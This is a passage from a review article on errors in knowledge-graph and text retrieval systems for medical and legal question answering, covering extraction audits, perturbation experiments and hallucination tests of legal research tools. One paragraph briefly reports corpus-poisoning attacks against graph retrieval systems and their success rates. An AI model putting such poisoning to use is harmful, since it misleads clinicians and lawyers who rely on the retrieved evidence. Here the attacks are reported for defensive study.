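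This triple had a quality score of 0.90 out of 1 and full marks for fitting the schema. An auditor who asked only whether the passage supported it would probably have accepted it. Lost conditions made up 6.6% of the errors in the audit, but Hu and colleagues warn that they may carry substantial clinical risk, because advice meant for some patients then appears to apply to all. Dose limits, such as the 20 mg threshold for atorvastatin, can be lost in the same way.

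### What each audit counted

The oldest figures here are for SemRep, a program that matches phrases in biomedical text to UMLS concepts and extracts the relations between them. *SemaTyP* (Sang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) quotes a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.55 for SemRep.

Three more recent checks examined graphs built with language models. *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management* (Kang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared extracted triples with 619 that experts had written from 200 research abstracts on lifestyle and chronic disease. *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) reports two clinicians' ratings of 50 links between diagnoses, drugs and procedures. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and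 colleagues, 2026) examined 6,014 triples that its system had extracted while researching 100 general topics on the web.

| Audit | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SemRep, quoted by Sang and colleagues | Correct triples found in biomedical text | Precision 73%, recall 55% |
| Kang and colleagues | Experts' triples; incomplete ones count as wrong | Precision 88%, recall 90% |
| Das and colleagues | Facts in 40 cancer reports | 26% incorrect, 0.2% hallucinated |
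| Belova and colleagues | A language model's verdict on whether the text supports the triple | 40% passed for Qwen3-32B's graph |
| Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues | Clinicians' general knowledge | Mean rating 4.84 out of 5 |
| Shi and colleagues | Support in the evidence collected from the web | 2.4% anomalous |

These audits don't support ranking the graphs from best to worst, because they defined errors differently. Kang and colleagues counted a triple as wrong if it left out an essential condition, such as the population studied. Shi and colleagues sorted their anomalies into loosely relevant triples (1.48% of the total), ungrounded ones (0.65%) and those with a distorted meaning or direction (0.27%). None of these categories is specifically for lost conditions, so the diuretic triple might have passed. Shi and colleagues also did not count facts the system failed to extract. An extractor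 that took one obvious fact from each page could have a very low anomaly rate and still produce a nearly useless graph.

The clinicians rated whether each link was medically plausible. The links had no source sentences to check because Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues found pairs of codes that often occurred together in hospital records and had a language model choose the relation between them. The clinicians saw five links from each of the ten most common relation types, one of which was "no significant relation". Contraindications were not among the ten, so the 4.84 rating is reassuring about common links but provides no evidence on one of the types where an error could do the most harm.

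Das and colleagues' results show how much the definition matters even within one study. Of 4,127 extracted attributes, 1,074 were incorrect but only seven counted as hallucinated, so a developer could truthfully advertise the same graph as having a 0.2% hallucination rate or a 26% error rate. In a separate evaluation based on agreement between three language models, the model that had done the extraction scored 98–100% for factual accuracy. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 26% error rate and suggests that agreement between models is a poor substitute for expert labels.

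Using a model as judge causes similar problems in *GraphMERT*. When Qwen3-32B judged whether the text supported each triple, a graph built by Grok 4 Fast scored 79.4% and GraphMERT's own graph scored 69.8%. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, Grok's graph scored 73.3% and GraphMERT's scored 79.7%. Qwen3-32B also judged whether triples used their relations properly, and it fully accepted only 53.4% of the human-curated triples from UMLS. Either many of those triples are odd or the judge is too strict, so its percentages are not ordinary error rates.

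A triple, like an answer, can also be faithful to its source without being true. Belova and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 a passage about chronic kidney disease that focused on subtle changes in the brain, and asked them to complete the triple (chronic kidney disease, has finding site, ...). The answer in UMLS is the kidney, but three of the models did not give it. Gemini 2.5 Pro named a part of the brain and quoted the passage, which described the disease as having "observable findings" there. Belova and colleagues count this as an error, but an auditor who checked the triple only against its source could reasonably have accepted it.

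All six audits used medical or general text. Belova and colleagues advise against relying on graphs written by language models in medicine or law, but they tested no legal documents.

### Errors along a path

An error rate that looks tolerable for single triples becomes more serious when an answer depends on several of them. If each link is correct with probability p and errors are independent, the probability that all n links on a path are correct is pⁿ. For three links at 90% precision:

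0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

So about 73% of such three-link paths are fully correct. At SemRep's precision of 73%, only 39% would be. By the same arithmetic, a graph with 55% recall would contain all three links of a true chain only 17% of the time.

Errors are often not independent, though. Belova and colleagues found the same malformed triples recurring across different passages, because the model misapplied a relation in the same way each time. Difficult passages may also produce several errors at once. If wrong links cluster on the same paths, fewer paths contain an error. With 90% precision at every step, the share of correct three-link paths can range from 70%, if no path has more than one wrong link, to 90%, if the links on a path are always right or wrong together. The figure of 73%, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the worst case.

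When errors cluster, the same kind of question fails every time, and a hospital that tests a random sample of questions may miss the problem. The calculation assumes that the retriever picks paths at random. A retriever that looks for the shortest path may favour false links, because an invented link between two distant nodes is a shortcut. The paths the model receives would then contain more errors than the average error rate for triples suggests.

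Some systems score paths in a way that hides this compounding. Kang and colleagues give each link a confidence based on the design and number of the studies behind it, then take the geometric mean along the path:

PathScore = (c₁ × c₂ × ... × cₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean gives a path of three links, each with a confidence of 0.9, a score of 0.9, the same as a single such link. This is useful for comparing paths of different lengths, but a doctor should not read the score as the probability that the path is right. The confidence of each link does not directly measure extraction accuracy either. Among triples with a confidence above 0.8, 10 out of 180 were wrong. If those errors were independent, about 84% of three-link paths made from such triples would be fully correct.

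The scores are somewhat informative. Error rates fell from 16.1% in the lowest confidence group to 5.6% in the highest, and correct answers had a higher average PathScore than incorrect ones (0.80 versus 0.62).

### More evidence, but less of it relevant

Wu and colleagues argue that faulty graph construction explains why graph systems often do worse than plain text retrieval. In a preliminary study on medical data, the graph system GFM-RAG retrieved 84.3% of the evidence needed, compared with 71.8% for text retrieval. But the relevance of what it retrieved was 38.5%, compared with 62.9% for text retrieval, and the graph systems' answers were less accurate.

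These figures are consistent with the argument but do not prove it. GFM-RAG also searches differently from a text system, so its retriever may have caused some of the irrelevant material to be included. Recall is also not always higher. HippoRAG2 found less of the needed evidence than text retrieval did on complex medical questions in GraphRAG-Bench.

In a second experiment, which tests the graph more directly, Wu and colleagues removed triples whose pattern of entity types and relation was rare in the collection. Removing 40% of these triples raised accuracy from 64.85% to 65.28%. The gain is too small to mean much, but the lack of any apparent loss is striking. This kind of pruning needs care in medicine, because a contraindication may be rare in the text and still determine the answer.

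The study also found conflicting links, which Wu and colleagues attribute to extracting each passage separately. MemGraphRAG addresses this with a shared memory of relation patterns, facts and source passages. One agent checks each new triple for possible conflicts with existing ones. If it finds any, another agent reads the source passages for both and decides whether to drop, merge or qualify the triples. This should work well when one of the triples is an extraction error. But when two guidelines disagree, their wording alone may not show which one to follow, and deleting either triple would hide the disagreement from the doctor. Li and colleagues' graph of Chinese patent medicines included both statements in such cases.

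### The diabetes-guideline study

Most systems that detect doubtful triples use the information once, to decide what goes into the graph. In a study from August 2026, Hu and colleagues instead stored a quality score with each triple and used it again when answering questions. The score is the weighted average introduced earlier, with λ set to 0.3, so that evidence counts for 70% and fit with the schema for 30%:

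Q(t) = 0.3 · SchemaConf(t) + 0.7 · EvidScore(t)

Each part is itself a weighted average:

SchemaConf = 0.30 · entities + 0.25 · relation + 0.35 · types + 0.10 · direction

EvidScore = 0.30 · model agreement + 0.20 · passage support + 0.50 · human review

The "types" term measures whether the relation joins the kinds of things it is meant to join, such as a drug and a disease. Passage support rises with the number of passages that yielded the triple. For human review, a triple scores 1 if a person accepted it and 0.5 if no one has reviewed it.

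Suppose a triple fits the schema perfectly and all three models extracted it, but from only one passage. It scores 0.91 if a person has accepted it and 0.73 if nobody has reviewed it. The system labels triples that score at least 0.85 as "core", those from 0.70 to 0.85 as "extended" and the rest as "exploratory", so a reviewer's approval moves this triple from "extended" to "core".

Q(t) also gives little weight to direction. Direction makes up a tenth of SchemaConf, which makes up three tenths of Q(t), so a triple that fails the direction check loses only 0.03. A reversed triple that joins a drug and a disease will probably lose points for mismatched types as well, but one that reverses cause and effect between two diseases will not, because the types still match. The formula does not check whether a triple has dropped a condition stated in the source text.

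For each question, the system ranks triples by 0.4 · Q(t) + 0.6 · relevance. It gives the model the top 15, grouped by quality level, and five guideline passages from a text search. The prompt instructs the model to rely mainly on core triples and not to present exploratory ones as definite.

Hu and colleagues tested this on 301 questions whose answers required particular triples from the graph. They counted an omission when the answer left out the required knowledge completely, and a conflict when it contradicted the graph or the guideline. Compared with the same model, GLM-4-Plus, answering without retrieval, the system reduced omissions from 16.3% to 5.3% and conflicts from 16.3% to 2.7%. This comparison measures the benefit of the whole system, including its text search, so it cannot isolate the effect of the graph or the quality score.

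The tests that added one part at a time are more informative. Text and graph retrieval without a quality score reduced omissions to 8.3%, and ranking by Q(t) reduced them further to 5.0% (p = 0.031). Retrieval therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and the quality score for a smaller but statistically significant part. The numbers are consistent with the ranking fixing 14 omissions and causing four new ones. Labelling the triples by quality level then reduced conflicts from 4.7% to 2.7%, consistent with ten fixed and four created, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.180).

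GLM-4-Plus also helped extract the graph and judged the answers, which may have favoured its own output. On a subset of 60 questions, conflicts fell from 25.0% to 3.3% when GLM-4-Plus wrote the answers, from 20.0% to 5.0% when DeepSeek-V3 did, and only from 15.0% to 10.0% when Qwen-Max did. Two diabetes clinicians who did not know which system had written each answer also preferred the full system to no retrieval, by 4.68 to 4.21 on a five-point scale. The improvement is therefore probably real, though smaller than the conflict rates suggest.

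Even with the full system, 28.8% of factual claims lacked sufficient support in the evidence, counting partly supported claims as half. Without retrieval, the figure was 72.1%.

The questions were also easier than questions from a hospital would be, because Hu and colleagues wrote them from paths they knew were in the graph. Of the 16 remaining omissions, 15 happened because the retriever failed to find the required triple. With questions from real doctors, some of the required triples would not be in the graph at all.

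The audit results for the update to the graph are more worrying. Expert review and normalisation had reduced about 95,000 raw triples from the earlier guidelines to 15,636. The researchers then added automatically scored triples from the 2024 edition, and these make up more than half of the final 34,672. In the audit of these newer triples, an estimated 47.6% of those in the best class for schema fit were correct, compared with about 94% of the core triples from the earlier guidelines. An update can therefore make a graph much less reliable than it was when its builders first checked it.

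### Schemas, reviewers and source passages

A fixed schema is good at removing nonsense, such as a triple that gives an urban area as the site of a disease. In Hu and colleagues' audit, fewer than 1% of the triples with the worst schema fit were correct. But a false statement that a drug treats a disease fits the schema as well as a true one. The strictest schema filter they tried kept 6,378 triples, of which about 3,155 (49%) were correct. Their graded score put 13,244 triples in its best class, of which about 6,304 (48%) were correct. Compared with the graded score, the strict filter lost half of the correct triples and barely improved precision.

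GraphMERT builds the schema into the extraction. Belova and colleagues trained a small model on the diabetes papers and 28,533 UMLS triples, so that it learned how each of 28 relations is normally used. The model predicts words that could complete a triple, a larger language model assembles them into a phrase, and software discards triples that differ too much from the source sentence. This filter removed about 91% of the candidates.

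With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the source text supported 69.8% of the triples in GraphMERT's graph, compared with 40.2% in the graph that Qwen3-32B extracted itself. Nearly a third of GraphMERT's triples failed this check. Some were incomplete, such as one linking gestational diabetes to "twin" instead of "twin pregnancy". Others overstated causation, including one that made diabetes the cause of tuberculosis. In a question-answering test with 69 questions, GraphMERT's graph scored 59.4% and Qwen3-32B's scored 50.2%, a difference of only about six answers.

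Another way to filter triples is to require repetition. Sang and colleagues dropped every triple that SemRep had extracted only once, which cut their collection from 39.1 million to 17.7 million. This removes many accidental errors, along with any true fact that only one paper reports. It does little about systematic errors. The experts found 82 wrong triples even among those that all three of Hu and colleagues' models had extracted from the 2024 guideline. Compared with the wrong triples that only one model had extracted, these were less often plain factual errors and more often had an imprecise relation.

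A language model can also check the triples, but it introduces new mistakes. Kang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to look for errors in the 631 triples extracted from their test abstracts, 74 of which were wrong. It flagged 43 triples, of which 32 were wrong, and it corrected 29 of those. The other 11 flagged triples were correct, and it changed all of them to errors. Precision rose from 88% to 91%. The result would have been better if a person had reviewed the flagged triples instead of the model rewriting them.

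Expert review is the best of these methods at catching a lost exception, provided the reviewer reads the passage as well as the triple. But at one minute each, checking the 95,000 raw triples in the diabetes study would take one person about 40 working weeks, and every new edition adds more work. It therefore makes sense to review contraindications, doses and adverse reactions first. Hu and colleagues follow a similar principle in their prompt, which allows exploratory triples on these subjects only as reference material.

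Keeping the source passage beside each triple takes much less work and deals directly with lost conditions. In the diuretics example, one of the triple's two recorded source passages contained the warning about gout. A system that always supplied source passages with triples would have given the model the exception, even if the graph had no node for gout. The passage also lets a doctor or lawyer see when a link is invented or reversed.

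Attaching the source passage to a triple only helps if the model or the reader takes the passage into account. The extra text makes the prompt longer, and a model may still follow a short, definite triple instead of the qualified sentence next to it. The passage also cannot help with a fact that nobody extracted, so it is worth running an ordinary text search as well. For a sizeable graph, the most practical combination is probably a schema to remove nonsensical triples, expert review of the relations that could cause the most harm, and the original passage with every triple that reaches the model.

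## Experiments with wrong, missing and conflicting evidence

An audit can find a wrong or missing triple, but it does not show how the error affects the answer. The model might repeat the error, detect it, or answer from what it learned in training instead of the graph. Researchers can separate these possibilities with an intervention, in which they change one piece of evidence, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes.

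In the question about adagrasib and simvastatin, a tester can delete the triple that identifies adagrasib as a strong inhibitor of CYP3A. The remaining facts then no longer support a warning, and the system should report that the evidence is insufficient. If the tester instead changes "strong" to "weak", the system should stop citing the rule against strong inhibitors. If the warning never changes, it does not depend on that triple. The patient would be safe, but the displayed path would not be the reason for the warning.

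### Three conflicts

The graph and the text conflict when a triple disagrees with its own source, as with the diuretic triple that lost its exception for gout. The system should normally follow the source passage, because the triple only summarizes it. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) describes a way to test whether it does, in which the researchers delete a date, place or other qualifier from a triple but leave the passage intact. A medical version could delete the exception for gout and check whether the answer still mentions it.

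Two sources can conflict even when the system has extracted both correctly. For example, Lupin and the FDA rate erythromycin differently. The system should show both ratings or apply a stated rule about which source has authority.

Evidence can also conflict with what the model learned in training. A new guideline should override that training and a false document should not, but the model may be unable to distinguish the two.

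### GRACE: five versions of each graph

The most detailed of these experiments on graphs, *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), covers missing, distracting and altered evidence. The researchers took questions paired with database queries for Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. They ran each query to find the answer and the path to it, extracted the surrounding part of the graph, and made four altered versions. The table uses their example, "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?" Its last column gives accuracy in percent over all questions when the system always consulted the graph.

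| Version | Change | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | Euro | 60.9 |
| Broken | Remove a link that the answer needs | Insufficient information | 54.6 |
| Similar entities | Add plausible alternatives, such as the former French franc | Euro | 59.3 |
| Hubs | Add well-connected entities, such as the EU | Euro | 59.9 |
| Swapped | Replace the euro with the French franc | French franc | 42.4 |

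Every version had the same four answer options: the true answer, the swapped one, "Insufficient information to answer" and another wrong answer. The researchers kept 4,028 questions for which all five versions worked, which gave 20,140 tests. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, wrote the answers.

Distracting facts lowered accuracy by less than two points, but swapping the answer in the graph lowered it by 18.5 points. Even when given the complete evidence, the model was wrong on nearly four in ten questions. The score on swapped answers measures whether the model follows the graph, not whether its answers are true. A model with a high score would be more likely to follow a hospital's newly updated guidelines, but also more likely to repeat the error in a wrong triple.

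Pham and colleagues then tried to help the model use the graph. They trained a small network to score how relevant each fact was to the question, and passed these scores to the model alongside the unchanged graph. In a second version, the network also estimated the probability c(q, S) that the graph S contained enough to answer question q. A gate then applied this rule:

answer = "insufficient information" if c(q, S) < τ; otherwise, the model's own answer

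The network learned c(q, S) from pairs of complete and broken graphs, and the researchers chose the threshold τ on 300 separate questions. This comparison used a new baseline run, so its first row differs slightly from the figures above (accuracy in percent):

| Set-up | Complete | Broken | Similar entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 62.8 | 55.4 | 62.1 |
| Graph and relevance scores | 69.0 | 47.4 | 66.6 |
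| Graph, relevance scores and gate | 69.0 | 67.9 | 60.1 |

The relevance scores helped when the graph contained the answer, but made the model worse at detecting when the answer was missing. For example, facts about Paris and France remain relevant even when the link to the currency is missing. Most medical and legal systems also rank evidence by relevance, and a prompt full of relevant facts about a drug can still lack the contraindication.

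The gate raised average accuracy over all five versions from 57.2% to 62.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.0 to 6.2 points for the gain. However, it refused some answerable questions, especially when the graph contained similar entities. Part of the gain on broken graphs may also be an artefact, because about 99% of them contained the label "Unknown entity", which the network could have learned to detect. A real graph with a missing link would not contain this label.

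Abstention scores are easy to misread without the score on complete graphs, because a system that always declined to answer would score 100% on broken graphs. One retriever, which selects connected parts of the graph, scored 69.9% on broken graphs, better than the gate, but only 31.3% on complete ones.

The study also tested routers, which save time by predicting from the question alone whether the model needs the graph. One router skipped the graph for 68% of questions. Accuracy on complete graphs fell only from 60.9% to 59.5%, but on swapped graphs it fell from 42.4% to 32.7%. Such a router skips retrieval when the model seems to know the answer already, even if a changed guideline or statute has made that answer wrong.

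These results come from one model answering general-knowledge questions. Microsoft's GraphRAG returned a usable answer in only 30% of its tests, so the experiment does not show how it ranks against the others.

### When a needed link is missing

GRACE's broken graphs lack the path to the answer, so the system should decline. In practice, other links are often enough to work out the answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark called BRINK to test this case in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (2025). They used software to find rules such as "a parent's child is a sibling". They then deleted a direct fact, such as the triple naming Jaxon Bieber as Justin Bieber's brother, but kept the triples that link both to their father. To check that the questions were still answerable, they gave GPT-4o the remaining path and the rule, and it answered 90% to 94% correctly.

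The six systems tested did much worse at finding the deleted answers. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) reports that on BRINK's Wikidata questions, the F1 of StructGPT, the best system without special training on complete graphs, fell from 0.81 to 0.40. The best system trained for the task fell only from 0.79 to 0.68. BRINK's original tests used Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so newer models may reason better over the remaining links.

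A measure that requires only one correct answer per question can hide this loss. Zhou and colleagues also tested the method from *Generate-on-Graph* (2024), which lets the model fill gaps from its own knowledge, on a graph of family relations. The share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 60% to 58%. But among those questions, the share of responses that included the deleted answer fell from 96% to 28%. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a plausible list of interacting drugs that omits one.

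When a link is missing, some models abstain, some guess and some answer from memory. The best figure for abstention comes from GRACE, where the model chose "insufficient information" for 55.4% of broken graphs. Pham and colleagues do not report how many of the other responses were guesses and how many came from memory.

For most tests, BRINK replaced names with random numbers so that the model could not recognise anyone. Restoring the names raised scores, which BRINK attributes to memory, although names could also help a model judge which facts matter. Some errors look like guesses from irrelevant evidence. When asked for the source of New York City's mortgage figures, one system answered "Pace University", because the retriever had found a path to that university and none about mortgages.

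Missing links near the answer do far more damage than missing links near the entity named in the question. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, removed up to 30% of the links supplied with each of 1,050 questions and tested 13 systems. Removing links near the answer lowered F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points, while removing links at random lowered it by 1.9 to 12.1. Removing links near the entity named in the question never lowered F1 by more than 4.2 points, and several systems improved. Among four models given the graph directly, removing links near the answer lowered F1 by an average of 30.2 points on questions with several answers and 14.4 on questions with one.

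A graph's overall completeness is therefore a poor guide to its safety, because thousands of missing links may be harmless while a single missing contraindication could be dangerous. However, Wang and colleagues gave no credit for declining to answer, so a system that sensibly abstained would score the same as one that guessed wrong.

An incomplete graph is often still better than none. For *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) deleted one link from a shortest path to each answer. All three systems in that study did better with a damaged graph than without one. On one question set, the accuracy of RoG, which plans its paths in advance, fell from 76.8% to 65.4% when the graph was damaged, but was 50.5% with no graph. By contrast, *Generate-on-Graph* reports that Think-on-Graph, which searches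 link by link, did worse than a model without a graph at that paper's 40% level of incompleteness. A test of a medical or legal system should therefore include the model without its graph.

Text search provides some protection when a graph is incomplete. *A2RAG* (2026) describes an experiment that deleted parts of a graph but left the documents intact. Graph-only retrieval got much worse, while the results of a hybrid of graph and text retrieval moved towards those of text retrieval.

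### False documents

False evidence can reduce a model's accuracy more in one form than in another. In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) gave models documents containing factual errors, either as text or as a graph built from them by Microsoft's GraphRAG. GPT-4o-mini answered 96% of the questions correctly with no documents, 71% with the false text, and 11% with the graph under similar instructions.

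One possible reason is that extraction reduces a doubtful passage to a flat statement, without the wording that might have led the model to reject it. Accuracy with the graph also depended on the instructions, ranging from 0% to 35% across four sets. It was 0% when the instructions told the model to use only the documents. GPT-3.5 scored only 9% with text and between 1% and 24% with the graph. Both models are old, so the experiment is better evidence that the risk exists than of how large it is now.

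Text retrieval has the same basic problem. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) changed names, dates or logic in documents, or added distracting evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 63.0% accurate with these documents. Telling it to override them when they conflicted with established facts raised accuracy to 73.5%, and a five-step procedure for comparing the documents with its own knowledge raised it to 78.1%.

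That instruction works when the model is right and the document is wrong. It could do harm when a court has just reversed a precedent or a regulator has added a warning, because the model's "established facts" would be out of date. Checking a document's date and authority before retrieval avoids leaving the model to decide whether to trust it.

Attackers can also corrupt sources deliberately. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, found that graph systems resisted an existing attack better than text retrieval did. On medical questions, the attack succeeded 69.5% of the time against text retrieval and 57% to 59% against two graph systems. But graphs have a new weakness, because many questions can depend on the same relation. An attack designed for graphs succeeded up to 98% of the time. A hospital or law firm therefore needs to control who can add documents to the collection,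 as well as who can edit the graph.

### Contradictory medical abstracts

Medical sources can disagree without anyone tampering with them. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Contradictions in Context*, using text retrieval rather than a graph. They took standard patient questions, such as whether a medicine has side effects, from leaflets on 1,476 medicines. The leaflets, published through Australia's medicines regulator, also served as the reference answers. The researchers then searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for abstracts from 1975 to 2025.

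A language model trained on biomedical text estimated how likely each pair of similar sentences was to be contradictory. The score for two abstracts, a and b, was the highest value among their sentence pairs:

C(a, b) = max P(contradiction | s, t), over similar sentences s in a and t in b

For each question, the researchers gave five models the abstracts most similar to the question, those with the highest average contradiction scores, or those with the lowest. The table shows ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the leaflet.

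| Model | Most similar | Least contradictory | Most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Med-LLaMA3 8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 |

Javadi and colleagues report that scores were on average 18.2% lower with the most contradictory abstracts than with the most similar ones, but their figures give a drop of about 12% to 13%. Scores were also about 9% lower with the least contradictory abstracts than with the most similar ones. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from replacing the most similar abstracts, and the contradictions may account for only about 4%.

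ROUGE-1 measures word overlap rather than medical accuracy. An answer could score well and still be dangerous, because "take this medicine with food" and "do not take this medicine with food" share most of their words. The study shows that the choice of abstracts affects the answer, but it does not measure how often contradictions lead to wrong medical advice.

A graph built from these abstracts would contain the same disagreements. They would be harder to resolve if the triples left out dates or patient groups, but they could be easier to find, because software can search for triples that give the same drug incompatible ratings. To isolate the effect of a contradiction, researchers would need to keep the relevant evidence fixed, add one contradictory triple, and have clinicians judge the answers.

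### Does the displayed path explain the answer?

Developers often present the path through the graph as an explanation of the answer. Interventions show two ways in which this can fail.

A model can answer wrongly even when the retriever has found a path that supports the right answer. This happened in about three in ten of BRINK's failures. In one case, the evidence stated that the actor Ian Holm's spouse was Penelope Wilton, but when asked who his spouse was, the model answered "Marriage", a term from an unrelated path.

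Unused paths are harder to notice when the answer is right, because the model may have known it already. LegalGraphRAG's developers found some of these cases when systems predicted the right charge without retrieving the article behind it. Pham and colleagues' swapped graphs reveal more. The model answered correctly with 60.9% of complete graphs but gave the graph's answer with only 42.4% of swapped ones. So for at least 18.5% of all questions, or three in ten of those it got right with the complete graph, the model gave the graph's answer when that answer was true but not when the researchers changed it. Some of its responses to the swapped graphs may have been "insufficient information", which could mean that the model read the graph and rejected its answer. But a user who saw only the complete graph and the right answer couldn't tell whether the model had used the graph.

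A model can also rely on a path that is wrong. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, describes a question about which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the retriever selected Ramesses II, the pharaoh of the neighbouring temple. The model gave the same wrong answer five times, each time with a coherent path. Across question sets that included medical research and clinical topics, all five answers agreed in 42% of the graph system's errors and 59% of the errors made with text retrieval.

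Other checks caught most of these errors. In the Osireion case, the retrieved passages contradicted the answer. Julka tried accepting an answer only when the repeated answers agreed and both the passages and the graph supported it. This raised accuracy among accepted answers from 69.7% to 91.9%, but the system accepted only 7.7% of its answers.

A model's written reasoning can be just as misleading as a path. Chen, Qian and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning from their five-step procedure, or cut it short, and measured the relative fall in accuracy:

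sensitivity = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Sensitivity was high only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedure also improved the accuracy of three Claude models by 2.2 to 4.6 points, but their answers depended much less on their written reasoning.

Deleting or changing a fact in the graph can show whether the model's answer depended on it, whereas a citation can show only that a source exists and agrees with the answer. Deletion is a weak test when the model also learned the fact in training, because the answer may stay the same even if the model had used the graph. Changing the fact is more revealing, although neither test shows that the fact is true.

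Defenders of graph systems can reply that a reviewer does not need to know how the model produced its answer. In the adagrasib example, the cited passages justify the warning even if the model drew it from its training data. The small trial of Chinese patent medicines supports the idea that reviewers can check sources in practice, since all five physicians could find the publication behind an answer.

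This is a good reply when the path is correct but unused. It is weaker when the path is wrong, because every link can be true and still be about the neighbouring temple. A reviewer therefore has to check each link and also whether the path answers the question. Even then, the reviewer will not find in the path any exception that the graph left out.

The reply also depends on every link having a source to open, but some systems fill gaps in the original graph by adding links. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) therefore measures separately whether an added link is correct and whether a passage supports it. A correct link with no supporting passage may improve the answer, but a doctor or lawyer can't check it against a source.

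## Independent tests and use in practice

A law firm or hospital that buys a finished product usually cannot see how the product finds its evidence, so it depends on independent tests. Few such tests exist in law. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews them and finds that new ones appear slowly while the field changes rapidly, and that they measure different tasks. Most of this evidence comes from text retrieval, so it applies only indirectly to graph-augmented retrieval.

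### Three legal research products in 2024

The best-known test is out of date because the products have changed. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and to two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, registered the questions publicly in March 2024 before running them, so they could not pick questions that made the products look bad. According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), Thomson Reuters gave the researchers access to the Westlaw product only after they had published a first version of the study.

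Eighty questions covered general legal research, including old bar exam questions. Another 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning it cited a source that did not support it. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona* is a hallucination, because that case is not about marriage. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. LexisNexis used the word more narrowly when it advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues accept that claim only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

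| Product | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19 | 62 | over 1 in 6 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low because it seldom gave a full answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error. With 202 questions, the margin of error on a rate of 17% is about 5 percentage points either way.

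For LexisNexis, this was a test of text retrieval. The researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI in April 2024, and the company added a knowledge graph to it that July, according to Dewey B Strategic's *LexisNexis Enhances Lexis+ AI with New Features, AI Models and Graphing* (2024).

Some of the errors were still ones that a citation graph should prevent. When asked about searching a car without a warrant, Lexis+ AI relied on the California decision *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* had overruled *Arturo D.* A triple such as (*Lopez*, overruled, *Arturo D.*) would have contained the missing fact.

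Having such facts in a database is not enough to prevent errors, though. Westlaw's tool already drew on KeyCite, Thomson Reuters' markers for how later courts have treated a case, but one of its answers still stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. A graph of links between cases would not help with other errors, in which the tool misinterpreted a judgment it had found. For example, it gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*, and elsewhere it presented a defendant's argument as the court's ruling.

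The rates in the table do not describe the products lawyers can buy today. LexisNexis renamed Lexis+ AI to Lexis+ with Protégé in February 2026. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the test also does not cover the Protégé assistant, released in January 2025, or Thomson Reuters' August 2025 release of CoCounsel.

### Eight text-retrieval systems in Luxembourg

Researchers who build the systems themselves can see which part causes an error. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed eight systems from the University of Luxembourg's earlier benchmark. None used a graph. Each combined keyword search (BM25) or embedding search (E5) with one of four language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4 or GPT-5. The questions covered the GDPR (the EU's data protection regulation) in English and a national civil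 code in French.

The evaluation splits each answer into claims and checks whether the evidence supports them. An answer counts as hallucinated if any claim is unsupported or contradicted. The Stanford definition classed a correct but uncited answer as incomplete rather than hallucinated, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

The rate ranged from 8.3% to 48.3% of answers on the benchmark's 317 questions. The researchers then had a legal expert write 142 new questions, half on each body of law, and reported results for the six systems without Mixtral. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

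| Search and model | GDPR, benchmark | GDPR, expert | Civil code, benchmark | Civil code, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
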